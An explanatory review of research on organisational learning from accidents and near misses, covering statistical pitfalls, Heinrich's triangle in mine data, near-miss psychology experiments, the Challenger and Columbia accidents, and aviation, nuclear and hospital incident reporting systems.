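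*My Accident or Yours?*, a later chapter by Dahlin and Baum, points out that a company can also learn through outsiders, by adopting an investigator's recommendations or complying with rules that a regulator bases on the pattern of accidents across the industry. Researchers who find in a panel study that a company improved after another company's accident cannot tell whether it learned this way or by direct imitation unless they also record what investigators and regulators did.

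### How chance can look like learning

A company that has an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, even if it changes nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An airline that averages one accident a year and has four in one year will probably have about one the next. Anyone who compares only those two years will see a 75% drop in accidents that is due entirely to luck.

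Comparing each company with its own average avoids most of this error but introduces a smaller one, because the average includes the bad year. Suppose an airline has 18 accidents in 18 years, four of them in one year. The other 17 years average 14/17, or 0.82 accidents, which is 18% below the airline's overall average of one. The airline appears to have learned from the bad year, but the years before it also look safer than average. Researchers can check for this error by testing whether accident rates are also below average in the years before an accident.

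The problem is worst for rare events. A mine with one fatal accident in 24 years has a perfect record in the other 23. But this kind of chance would lower the accident rate equally in all the other years, while the effect Madsen found in coal mines faded over five years. A mine that produced less coal for a year or two after a death would show the same pattern, unless the researcher adjusted for hours worked.

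Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, found a more serious fault in a common method. Many researchers use running totals of an organisation's past successes and failures to predict whether its next attempt will fail. Bennett and Snyder generated 1,000 random attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure, so no learning was possible. In their published example, the method still estimated that each past failure lowered the chance of another by 3.1 percentage points, more than the whole chance of failing. When they repeated the exercise with 1,000 random data sets, most of the results were statistically significant by the usual test.

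The error arises because the number of past successes rises between one failure and the next, while the number of past failures stays the same. Each failure therefore comes when the number of successes is at its highest for that stretch, so the equation estimates that successes raise risk. It then has to estimate that failures lower risk, because otherwise its predicted risk would keep rising as successes accumulated. Running totals also never settle around a stable average, which makes the ordinary significance tests unreliable.

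Bennett and Snyder then applied the method to real liver transplants in the United States. The results suggested that hospitals learned from patients who died within a day of surgery. But the apparent learning was about twice as large when Bennett and Snyder replaced the real deaths with random ones.

They suggest counting only the failures among a fixed number of recent attempts. They applied a test of this kind to about 111,600 transplants and found no sign of learning. If a patient had died within a day of the previous transplant, the next patient's risk of doing so was 0.74 percentage points higher; the usual risk is about 1.1%. Deaths in the nine transplants before the previous one made no clear difference.

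This test could easily miss slow learning. Hospitals averaged about nine days between transplants, so ten operations covered roughly three months. An airline that investigates an accident, redesigns its training and retrains its crews may need more than a year. A staff shortage or a run of difficult cases could also cause several deaths close together and hide an improvement.

The criticism applies most directly to Madsen and Desai's study of rocket launches, which used running totals of successes and failures. Baum and Dahlin used a variant with logarithms of operating and accident experience. Bennett and Snyder also list Haunschild and Sullivan's study as having a similar design, but it counted only events from the previous three years, which is close to the remedy Bennett and Snyder recommend. Its findings on the variety of causes are therefore more trustworthy than the launch study's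 claim that organizations learn more from failure than from success.

In 2026 the journal *Strategy Science* gave Bennett and Snyder its best paper award. According to the Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026), the judges said the flaw had "shaped an entire literature's conclusions about organizational learning". Bennett and Snyder are more cautious. They did not reanalyse the earlier studies one by one, and they say the adjustments in some of them may have reduced the error.

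Company closures can also distort the results. Many airlines failed or merged during the period that Haunschild and Sullivan studied. If accidents drive the most dangerous airlines out of business, the average airline becomes safer even if no airline has learned anything. Passengers still benefit, but from competition or regulation rather than from airlines learning through experience.

Even the studies that withstand these objections come from settings favourable to learning. Schulze, Barlow and Angus point out in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments* that the statistical evidence for learning from failure comes from activities in which failures are rare and their causes fairly clear. They think it is unclear when organisations learn from experiments that often fail for obscure reasons.

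### Whether minor accidents predict deaths

If minor accidents predicted deaths, companies would have many more warnings of them. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, an early writer on workplace safety, proposed, based on about 50,000 incidents, that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers often draw this ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many have concluded that preventing the accidents at the bottom will prevent deaths in proportion.

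Critics reply that minor and fatal accidents often have different causes. A programme that prevents strained backs may do nothing to prevent a mine roof from collapsing, even if strained backs outnumber deaths by a steady ratio. A study of British railways found that minor and severe events had consistent causes, but another study found distinct ones. Nobody can check Heinrich's original figures because his data are no longer available.

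*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) tested whether minor events at a mine predicted a death there the following year. It used government records on 27,446 American mines of all kinds from 2000 to 2012. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a given year.

| Event at the mine | Number recorded | Odds of a death next year, multiplied for each event | After adjusting for hours worked and the other events |
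|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury causing lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

The large numbers in the third column mostly reflect the size of the mine, because mines with more workers have more injuries of every kind and more deaths. Yorio and Moore estimate that doubling the hours worked raises the odds of a death by about 70%. After adjusting for mine size, ordinary injuries did not detectably predict deaths.

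Events without injury still did, probably because the law requires mines to report only serious ones, including explosions, unplanned roof falls and fires that burn for more than half an hour. About three-quarters of the events were falls of rock from the roof or the working face, which could have killed anyone underneath. Heinrich's critics would expect this result, since a fall of rock that misses everyone has the same cause as one that kills.

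The records also don't form Heinrich's triangle. For each mine-year with a death, there were about 220 injuries of the two less serious types but only 33 reported events without injury. Mines must report a much wider range of injuries than of harmless events, so these ratios depend on the reporting rules as well as on how dangerous the mines are.

The analysis also did not produce a consistent figure for how many minor events equal one severe event. Yorio and Moore say it would take about 83 events without injury to raise the risk of a death as much as one disabling injury, apparently by dividing 6.63 by 0.08. But the odds multiply with each event, so the unadjusted figures imply about 25 events and the adjusted figures about 16.

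When Yorio and Moore instead grouped mines by total working days lost to injuries, the results looked more like a triangle. Compared with mines that lost no days, the adjusted odds of a death were no higher at mines that lost 1–16 days, 1.75 times as high at those that lost 17–100 and 2.69 times as high at those that lost more than 100. However, they chose these groups after trying several and seeing where the effect changed, which tends to make a pattern look clearer than it is. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a follow-up, again found, with significant caveats, that less severe incidents can predict deaths the next year, but it used the same government databases.

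In Madsen's coal study, a minor accident made a death 7% less likely, which seems to contradict these findings. Both results could be true if mines with frequent minor accidents are more dangerous, but each accident makes the people there more careful for a while. An inspector could use the earlier findings to decide which mines to visit, and a manager could use Madsen's to judge whether responding to a minor accident helps.

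Yorio and Moore conclude that mines which reduce minor incidents can expect fewer deaths, though by an unknown amount. Their study cannot establish this, because poor management could cause both minor incidents and deaths. The effect also depends on how a mine lowers its numbers. Repairing weak roofs after harmless falls removes a cause of death, but discouraging miners from reporting injuries improves the mine's record without reducing the danger. Yorio and Moore list under-reporting as a limitation, and their data contain no independent count of injuries to show how common it was.

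## Experiments on how people judge near misses

A manager can treat a near miss as proof of danger or as proof that the defences work. The interpretation seems to matter, because the airlines that Madsen and colleagues studied improved only after near misses with obvious signs of danger. But accident records rarely show what anyone was thinking. Psychologists can test how a near miss affects judgment more directly by giving two groups the same decision, telling only one about a near miss, and comparing their choices.

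### What a near miss is evidence of

Suppose a rocket joint has two seals, and hot gas escapes only if both fail. Each seal has failed in one of ten tests, and the two fail independently. An engineer who divides failures by tests puts the chance of a leak at 1%. The next launch changes that estimate:

| Result of the next launch | First seal's failure rate | Second seal's failure rate | Chance that both fail |
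|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet flown | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1.0% |
| First seal holds | 1/11 | 1/10 | 0.9% |
| First seal fails, second holds | 2/11 | 1/11 | 1.7% |

The near miss in the last row adds one failure of the first seal and one success of the second. The failure nearly doubles the first seal's estimated chance of failure, while the success barely lowers the second's, so the near miss is bad news overall.

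But feeling safer after a near miss is sometimes reasonable. If the engineer already knew from thousands of tests that the first seal fails one time in ten, they would learn almost nothing about it from another failure. The chance of a leak would then fall to 0.9%, just as it does after an uneventful launch. Whether feeling safer is reasonable also depends on why the disaster didn't happen. A household learns something about its roof if the roof survives a hurricane, but not if by luck the storm turns away at the last moment.

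### Managers who escaped failure by luck

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. The manager's decisions led to a successful mission in one version, a failure in another, and a near miss in a third, where only luck prevented failure. Participants gave the manager about the same ratings after a near miss as after a success. Their ratings after a failure were significantly different.

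The participants apparently judged managers by how the mission ended and gave little weight to how close it had come to failing. If they had judged only the quality of the decisions, they would have had no reason to distinguish a lucky manager from an unlucky one who had made the same choices. In a real organisation, a manager who took a bad risk and got away with it could therefore keep a good reputation and take the same risk again. Dillon and Tinsley regard this as a missed chance to learn, for both the manager and the organisation.

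In other experiments, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near misses also change what people do next. In one, everybody saw the same data on failures, and one group also received a paragraph about near misses. In a computer exercise, students planned a vehicle's operations day by day and could look up information such as estimates of wheel damage. The instructions explained how their choices would affect their payoffs. People who knew about near misses tended to choose the riskier option.

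Dillon and Tinsley concluded that sensible updating, like that of the engineer who already knows the first seal well, did not explain the results. People felt safer, but they did not necessarily think failure had become less likely. Similarly, a driver can know the odds of crashing on ice and still feel calmer about an icy road after getting home safely the last time. If near misses affect people this way, giving them an accurate probability won't be enough to correct the mistake.

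### Escapes and almost-disasters

The team that had studied space missions also found that people with information about an earlier near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011). This held for both the general public and people with a special interest in risk. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* calls the second group professional risk experts and reports a similar effect on decisions about hurricanes.

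In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that whether a near miss made people bolder depended on how they interpreted it. People who thought of it as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time and took more risk. Thinking of it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this effect and encouraged precautions. The pattern appeared in decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, among people with different levels of real expertise.

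People can interpret the same near miss in two ways. Dillon's *Close encounters* gives the example of a house that survives a mudslide because of where some trees happen to stand. The owner may conclude that the house is in a safe place, or that it would have been destroyed if the trees had grown a few metres further along. Dillon thinks the second interpretation makes the possible harm more vivid but doesn't make another mudslide seem more likely.

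According to Dillon, people who focus on the harm a near miss could have caused are more likely to take precautions than those who focus on having escaped it. That comparison doesn't show whether they become more careful than people who have had no near miss. A vivid description of the harm may only undo the false reassurance of having escaped, in which case near misses would encourage less caution than safety managers hope.

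Evidence from real hurricanes is less alarming than the experimental results. In July 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead, so they had an obvious reason to stay at home when Hurricane Fran approached that September. Dillon cites a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who found that the earlier, unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions. Families deciding whether to flee also have forecasts, official orders and neighbours to consider, which a short written scenario leaves out or simplifies.

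People also differ in how they tend to interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire that measures this tendency, developed using answers from 298 people recruited online. Scores predicted how people responded to a near-miss disaster scenario. How a company reacts to a near miss may therefore depend partly on who reviews it.

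### Pilots who answer to a supervisor

To learn from danger, a person must recognise it and then work out what to do differently. In *Lessons We Don't Learn*, Morris and Moore (2000) studied how pilots take this second step after a near accident. They examined self-focused upward counterfactuals, which are thoughts about how one's own actions could have led to a better outcome.

A pilot who runs low on fuel and lands in a field might think, "If I had checked the gauge before take-off, this would not have happened." That thought tells the pilot what to do differently next time. The pilot would learn no such lesson from thinking "at least nobody was hurt" or "the controller should have warned me", although the second thought does contain a lesson for the controller.

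Morris and Moore first analysed reports in a NASA database, written by experienced pilots after dangerous incidents. They then ran experiments in which college students used a flight simulator and their accountability to an organisation varied. In both studies, people learned more when they had self-critical thoughts, and accountability to superiors made such thoughts less common.

The database study and the simulator experiment make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Pilots who answer to an employer may also fly different aircraft, follow stricter procedures or write more guarded reports, so the database alone cannot show that accountability reduced learning. In the simulator, the experimenters could change accountability while keeping the flying task the same. But the students they tested had no career at stake, unlike airline pilots, who worry about supervisors who can end theirs.

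A likely explanation is that people who expect blame prepare a defence that leaves out their own mistakes. This is one argument for non-punitive reporting. But pilots who think only about their own mistakes may overlook a confusing instrument or a bad procedure. Haunschild and Sullivan made a similar point about airlines that blame an accident on one person.

Morris and Moore's finding complements the hurricane experiments. Imagining how an event could have been worse gives people a reason to act, and they can learn what to change by imagining how they could have avoided it.

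### Normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a history of the space shuttle launch, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how a whole organisation can come to accept warning signs, a process she called "normalization of deviance". Engineers notice a problem that the design does not allow for, investigate it, find a reason to think there is still a margin of safety, and approve the next flight. When that flight succeeds, they come to expect the problem. They then compare the next, slightly worse case with the last one they accepted instead of with the original design. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule or hiding anything, because each decision goes through the proper reviews.

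On several space shuttle flights before Challenger's last, hot gas had damaged the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. NASA and the boosters' manufacturer judged the damage an acceptable risk. The night before Challenger's last launch, the manufacturer's engineers argued that it was too cold to fly, but managers overruled them. On the January 1986 flight, the cold caused an O-ring to fail, and the shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven crew members (Wilson, Kirkpatrick and Magee, 2021, *Training for Mission Success*).

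The earlier near misses were even weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. All the previous launches had taken place in warmer weather, and rubber takes longer to seal when it is cold. In the two-seal example, relying on them would be like using ten warm-weather tests to estimate the second seal's failure rate in the cold.

NASA repeated the pattern with Columbia. On many flights, insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle, which had always returned safely. In January 2003 a piece of foam made a hole in the left wing during launch. The shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing seven more people. *Mission out of Control* (2024), a slide presentation on the accident, states that managers had become convinced "with little corroboration" that a foam strike could not be a concern. BST, a consultancy NASA hired to help change its safety culture, summarises the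 official investigation as finding that the agency's history and culture contributed to the accident as much as any technical failure.

Something similar can happen in more ordinary work. *Understanding nurses' experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* describes interviews with nurses who had come to see near-miss errors as part of the daily routine. One nurse with 12 years of experience no longer thought it necessary to report things that had become habits.

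Case studies of this kind have a weakness that the experiments avoid. After an accident, investigators know which warnings to look for, and the decision to ignore them seems reckless. But shuttle engineers accepted many other anomalies that never destroyed a spacecraft. To measure how dangerous that habit was, a researcher would have to track all the accepted anomalies, including those that didn't lead to an accident.

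### Trained professionals and whole organisations

Expertise gave little protection against misjudging near misses in these experiments. NASA staff made the same mistake as students when rating the lucky manager. Dolan (2019), in *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, reports research by Walmsley and Gilbey indicating that pilots misjudge close calls partly because of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. Most of those pilots flew small aircraft, so they may not be typical of airline crews. But 60 pilots with the additional qualification needed to fly by instruments also showed the bias, in a study described in PsyPost's *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias*.

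However, NASA staff reading a short scenario about an imaginary manager lack the test results, time to think and colleagues who might disagree that they would have at work. Their responses show that training does not remove outcome bias, but are weak evidence of how often it determines real decisions about launches or landings.

Less is known about how organisations judge near misses. Dillon names group decisions as a subject for future research, because nobody knows which interpretation a group will adopt when some members remember an escape and others an almost-disaster. A sceptical engineer could correct everyone else's error, or the majority could make the engineer's doubts seem excessive. Vaughan's account of Challenger suggests that formal reviews can make the error harder to reverse, since each approval becomes a precedent for the next. Tinsley thinks bad leadership sometimes explains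 why organisations fail to learn from near misses, but that more basic psychological factors also contribute.

The main finding has held up in several settings, but Dillon and Tinsley took part in most of the experiments. These were mostly new tests of the same idea, not exact repetitions, so they show that the effect is not limited to one scenario. They are less useful for ruling out a flaw that the team's methods might share. The studies of pilots provide some independent support, although they are more about outcome bias in general than about how people choose between two readings of a near miss.

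### Remedies that researchers have tested

One remedy is to remind people what is at stake before they judge a near miss. *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) reports three studies with MBA students and NASA managers and contractors. Subtle messages that encouraged a sense of accountability, stressed the project's importance or promoted caution about risk made people examine near misses more critically.

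This seems to contradict Morris and Moore, who found that accountability hinders learning. The difference may be that their pilots had to account for their own mistakes, while the people in the experiments with messages were judging events on a project. People have a reason to examine someone else's work closely when they must justify their judgement of it, but having to justify their own performance gives them a reason to avoid examining it. If so, a company would do better to hold reviewers responsible for the quality of their analysis than to punish the people who report.

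*Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* used a database of anomaly reports from unmanned NASA missions. People reported near misses at a higher rate when the organisation put more emphasis on safety and when the project's stakes were higher, and the combination had an additional effect. Better recognition probably explains at least part of this result, because both factors made people more likely to distinguish a near miss from a success in follow-up laboratory experiments. Important missions might also have more near misses, or more staff to notice them.

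People don't always report the near misses they recognise. In an article for HRZone, a researcher who studies bias in aviation writes that the outcome of unsafe behaviour has an overwhelming influence on whether people report it. If that is right, people are less likely to report unsafe behaviour that causes no harm, which is what a reporting system needs to record.

*Learning From Mistakes Before You Make Them* describes a survey in which staff of a hospital's radiation oncology department said how likely they would be to report various near misses. Whether they felt safe speaking up made a very large difference to their answers when harm had nearly happened, but almost no difference when the patient had been far from harm. The survey measured only what people said they would do, but it suggests that teaching staff to see near misses as almost-disasters could backfire in a workplace where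 they expect punishment, because they would be most afraid to report the events they take most seriously.

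## Incident reporting systems and what they achieved

In January 1974 United Airlines began inviting its pilots to report dangerous incidents anonymously, and promised not to punish them for what they disclosed. That October a crew reported a mistake they had made while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington. About six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and flew into a mountain.

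### TWA flight 514

On 1 December 1974 TWA flight 514 was heading for Dulles in cloud. It was 44 miles out and at 7,000 feet when the controller cleared it for the approach without mentioning an altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet, which was safe only much closer to the runway. The side view on the approach chart showed 1,800 feet but not the higher ground further out, although the view from above gave a minimum of 3,400 feet. The captain noticed the higher figure on the way down, but the crew decided the clearance overrode it. The plane flew into the high ground, killing all 92 people on board.

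United had looked into its own crew's report. According to the NTSB, the airline asked several other pilots to review the approach, and they all read the chart correctly. United therefore saw no need to recommend anything to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, but it sent a reminder to its own pilots and spoke to the control tower at Dulles.

Later accounts disagree about whether United notified the FAA. *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), published in CALLBACK, the newsletter of the reporting system set up after the crash, says it did, while the FAA's *Boeing 727-231* says the report stayed inside the airline. Both are partly right, since FAA staff at one airport had heard about the problem but nobody warned other airlines.

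The FAA's headquarters already knew of the general hazard. The US Air Force had questioned the rules on approach clearances since 1967. In July 1970 TWA itself wrote to the FAA that pilots and controllers disagreed on what a clearance without an altitude meant, and called the situation potentially disastrous. The FAA promised a study, issued a notice cautioning its controllers that December and cancelled it the following June. The NTSB listed the agency's failure to act in time as a contributing factor. Better sharing of United's report might have saved flight 514, but the FAA, which had the power to fix the problem, had not done so even after TWA warned it directly.

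After the crash, the FAA changed its procedures so that controllers gave altitude limits, and chart-makers made the minimum altitudes clearer. The agency also ordered airlines to fit ground proximity warning systems, which it regards as the most important result of the accident. It credits these devices and their successors with helping to cut the rate of such crashes from one in every three million flights to less than one in 20 million. Because a warning device works whether or not anybody files a report, the fall in this type of crash after 1974 is poor evidence that the reporting system, which began at about the same time, made flying safer.

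### How NASA handles a report

Witnesses at the NTSB's hearing testified that people kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The FAA announced a confidential reporting programme in May 1975, and that August it agreed that NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, would run it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA pays for it and grants immunity, while NASA receives reports from pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else involved in flying.

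The immunity has limits, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

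Two analysts read each report within five working days, and one may call the reporter with questions. They remove names and other identifying details, return the name strip to the reporter as proof of filing, and destroy the original report. NASA states that the system has never exposed a reporter's identity in more than two million reports.

NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, so when analysts see one, they send an alert to an organisation that can act on it, such as an airport, a manufacturer or the FAA. In 2023, for example, an alert about confusing taxiway markings led Los Angeles airport to promise a larger painted "X" in a better place. After another alert, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, and set a date to correct them.

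NASA's totals make it possible to compare the flow of reports with the flow of alerts:

| Period | Reports per year | Alerts per year | Reports per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–96 | about 17,000 | about 125 | 135 |
| 2014–23 | about 93,000 | about 156 | 600 |

Reports increased more than fivefold, while alerts increased by only a quarter. Pilots may now report more minor errors to gain immunity, or several people may report the same event. Fewer hazards may also remain to be found. Whatever the reason, the number of reports is a poor measure of how many hazards the system is bringing to light.

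The system has also influenced some general rules. According to CALLBACK's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), it contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during critical parts of a flight. But the newsletter acknowledges that no one can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

### Company programmes, flight data and pooled records

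NASA removes identifying details from the reports it receives, so an airline may never find out that one of its crews had a problem. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which dates from 1997, employees instead report to a group that usually includes their company, the FAA and their union. The group agrees on a correction instead of a punishment. FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2021) counts 262 participating companies.

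Government auditors called the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) "a missed opportunity", according to AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*. They faulted the FAA for unclear guidance, which allowed inconsistent use and potential abuse, and for having no central database in which to look for trends.

Airlines can also learn about errors that nobody reports. Under Flight Operational Quality Assurance, they routinely analyse recorder data from ordinary flights for events such as an unusually steep descent. As of 2021, the FAA had approved such programmes at 46 operators. Recorder data cannot show why a crew did something, which a written report often can, but it includes flights on which nothing went wrong, so airlines can calculate how often these events occur.

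The Flight Safety Foundation's *The Need for Learning From All Operations* (2022) illustrates why that matters with two imaginary areas of airspace. In the first, aircraft spend 70% of their time climbing or descending, and 70% of incidents happen during that time. In the second, they spend only 10% of their time climbing or descending, but 50% of incidents happen then. Per hour, climbing and descending is therefore no more dangerous than level flight in the first area, but nine times as dangerous in the second. Most people who see only the incident percentages want to deal with the first area.

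Since 2007 the FAA and the airlines have pooled these records in the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing system (ASIAS). By 2013 it held confidential voluntary data from airlines that operated 95% of US airline flights, according to a government audit reported by AIN (2019). The auditors found it much less useful for predicting risks, and the FAA's own inspectors had limited access to the confidential data. In a 2021 follow-up, the Department of Transportation's inspector general (DOT OIG) again found progress but wanted better prediction, ranking and communication of risks. The pooled data contained warnings of the January 2025 collision near Washington but did not prevent it.

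The FAA expects airlines to assess the risks that ASIAS identifies, and according to the agency's *Out Front on Airline Safety*, inspectors may increase their surveillance of an airline that has not done so.

### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Most of the claims about what this system achieved rest on the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), in which regulators, airlines, manufacturers and unions choose safety projects together. The US fatal accident rate had stopped falling in the early 1990s. According to ISHN, a workplace-safety magazine, the industry worried that if traffic doubled and the accident rate stayed the same, crashes would double too. Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. A White House commission then set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years.

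Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described CAST's method in AeroSafety World (2007). The first team studied ten well-documented crashes in which a working aircraft flew into the ground. It reconstructed the sequence of events in each crash, listed 106 possible remedies and scored how well each would have worked. A second team removed the remedies that were impractical or too expensive. Each member organisation sent senior people who could commit it to act. By October 2007 CAST had adopted 65 projects and completed 40.

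The 73% fall in the risk of fatal accidents that Matthews gives is an estimate by CAST, not a count of crashes. CAST's analysts weighted each past accident by its severity and estimated how much each project would have reduced the risk of that accident. Suppose there were two past crashes, one with a weight of 1 and the other 0.1. If experts think a device would have had a 60% chance of preventing the first and no chance of preventing the second, it removes 0.6/1.1, or 55%, of the total risk. If half of all aircraft had the device, they would credit it with a reduction of about 27%. Both the 73% figure and CAST's claim that spending $540 million over 13 years would save more than $670 million a year depend on the experts' judgement of their own projects.

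The better-known claim is that the US fatality risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. NHTSA (2016) credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". The decline averages about 16% a year, more than twice the long-run rate Barnett found worldwide. It also followed a plateau, so it is harder to dismiss as the continuation of an old trend.

But such figures are based on a small number of accidents. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts the equivalent of 13.9 full aircraft lost in 23 years, so one crash that kills everyone on board adds as much to the total as an average 20 months. The industry had also just had a very bad run of accidents, so some improvement was likely by chance alone.

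Even if CAST deserves much of the credit, its early success is mainly evidence for learning from accidents. It began with crash reports, and its team on runway collisions started using less serious incidents only later. ASIAS did not exist until 2007. The FAA nevertheless described voluntary reporting as integral to a 94% fall in the risk of a fatal accident since 1998, according to *FAA steps up on confidential safety reporting* from AOPA, an American pilots' association. Near-miss reports may well have contributed, but these figures cannot show how much.

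### What a rising number of reports means

The number of reports is the number of events multiplied by the share that people report. If 1,000 events happen in a year and crews report 5% of them, the system receives 50 reports. If events fall to 800 and crews report 10%, it receives 80. Reports rise by 60% even though flying has become safer. An analyst who saw only the reports could not tell this from a real increase in danger. Databases of AI incidents have the same problem.

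The number of incident reports depends partly on air traffic. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article, warns that people often treat these reports as a statistically valid sample when they are not.

Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, argues that an organisation with a poor reporting system will record fewer incidents even if it has more of them. He expects a company that starts to learn from incidents to report more of them while their severity falls. Comparing the two trends is useful because severe events are harder to hide. A company whose reports and serious accidents both rise probably has a safety problem, while one with more reports and fewer serious accidents may have become more candid.

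People are also more likely to report some types of mistake than others. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* describes interviews in which pilots operating in Greece said that fear of blame, stigma and career damage discouraged them from reporting. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* analysed 2,208 voluntary reports from European pilots and found that lessons were scarcest for incidents caused by poor decisions. Confidentiality helped, and Pierobon (2026) adds in *Trusting the Process* that people report only if they believe somebody will respond.

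Gao and colleagues (2021) examined the numbers of voluntary reports and accidents in US commercial aviation over time. According to *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), they found that accidents "Granger-cause" reports, meaning that past accidents help predict the number of reports even after allowing for past reports. A likely reason is that a crash makes crews more alert to danger or more willing to report it. A simple comparison of the two series could therefore link reporting with more accidents, even though the accidents came first.

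This finding neither shows that reports prevent accidents nor rules it out. One report about a misleading chart could save an aircraft without visibly changing a total of thousands. But the finding means that the best-known statistical test of voluntary reporting offers little support for the FAA's strong claims about such reporting. More encouragingly, Madsen and colleagues found that airlines improved after near misses with obvious signs of danger, though this concerns how airlines responded to events, not how many reports they collected.

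### Why nuclear operators inspect each other

In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It circulates lessons from events at member plants and also inspects the plants. Roughly every two years, a team that includes employees of other operators spends about two weeks at each plant watching the staff work, and INPO then grades the plant.

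INPO keeps its reports from the public, but the chief executives of all the companies learn how their plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how INPO dealt with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC shut down the reactors after it learned that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then put pressure on the company's board, and its top executives left.

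Rivals accepted this because they were, in the words of Rees's title, "hostages of each other". After Three Mile Island, every operator faced new rules and public hostility because of one company's failure, and each expected another accident to threaten the whole industry. US law also makes all reactor operators contribute to compensation if the damages from an accident at one plant exceed its insurance. And in 1979 most operators were local monopolies, so they could reveal their mistakes without losing customers to a competitor.

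About half of US reactors later passed to companies that sold power in competitive markets. The economist Catherine Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared them with the rest and found no sign that safety had deteriorated. Competition therefore need not destroy an arrangement of this kind once it exists, but the comparison does not show whether competitors would have created one.

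Operators from around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, three years after Chernobyl. It also organises peer reviews, but it has less influence over its members than INPO has over its own, because WANO's members work under many different governments and insurers. Tepco, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, was a member. After the 2011 disaster there, WANO made its reviews more frequent and widened them to cover preparation for severe accidents.

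It is hard to measure what either body achieved. INPO began work just as the NRC tightened its rules, which makes it difficult to separate their effects. Every American operator joined INPO, so there are no similar plants outside it to compare. Its reviews did not prevent the serious combination of faults found at Davis-Besse in 2002.

### Hospitals copied the reports

Hospitals are a better test, because they adopted reporting on a large scale without most of what accompanies it in aviation. In 2000 the US Department of Veterans Affairs asked NASA to run a version of ASRS for its hospitals. In 2003 England and Wales opened a national system that soon received more than a million reports a year.

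Researchers can measure harm in hospitals without these reports. They search a random sample of patients' records for signs of trouble, such as a drug used to reverse an overdose, and then judge whether the care caused an injury. Landrigan, Parry and colleagues (2010), in *Temporal Trends in Rates of Patient Harm Resulting from Medical Care*, did this for 2,341 admissions to ten hospitals in North Carolina between 2002 and 2007. They chose the state because its hospitals had been unusually active in patient safety. They found about 25 injuries per 100 admissions, and no significant change over the six years.

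Bates, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care*, reviewed 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. Care had injured nearly a quarter of the patients at least once, and there were about 35 injuries per 100 admissions. Comparisons with the earlier North Carolina study don't give a reliable trend, because the hospitals, records and reviewers were all different. The overall injury rate was 40% higher in Massachusetts, but the rate of preventable injuries was half as high, at about 8 per 100 admissions compared with 16, because reviewers judged only 23% of the injuries preventable, compared with about 63% in North Carolina. The lack of progress within North Carolina is stronger evidence.

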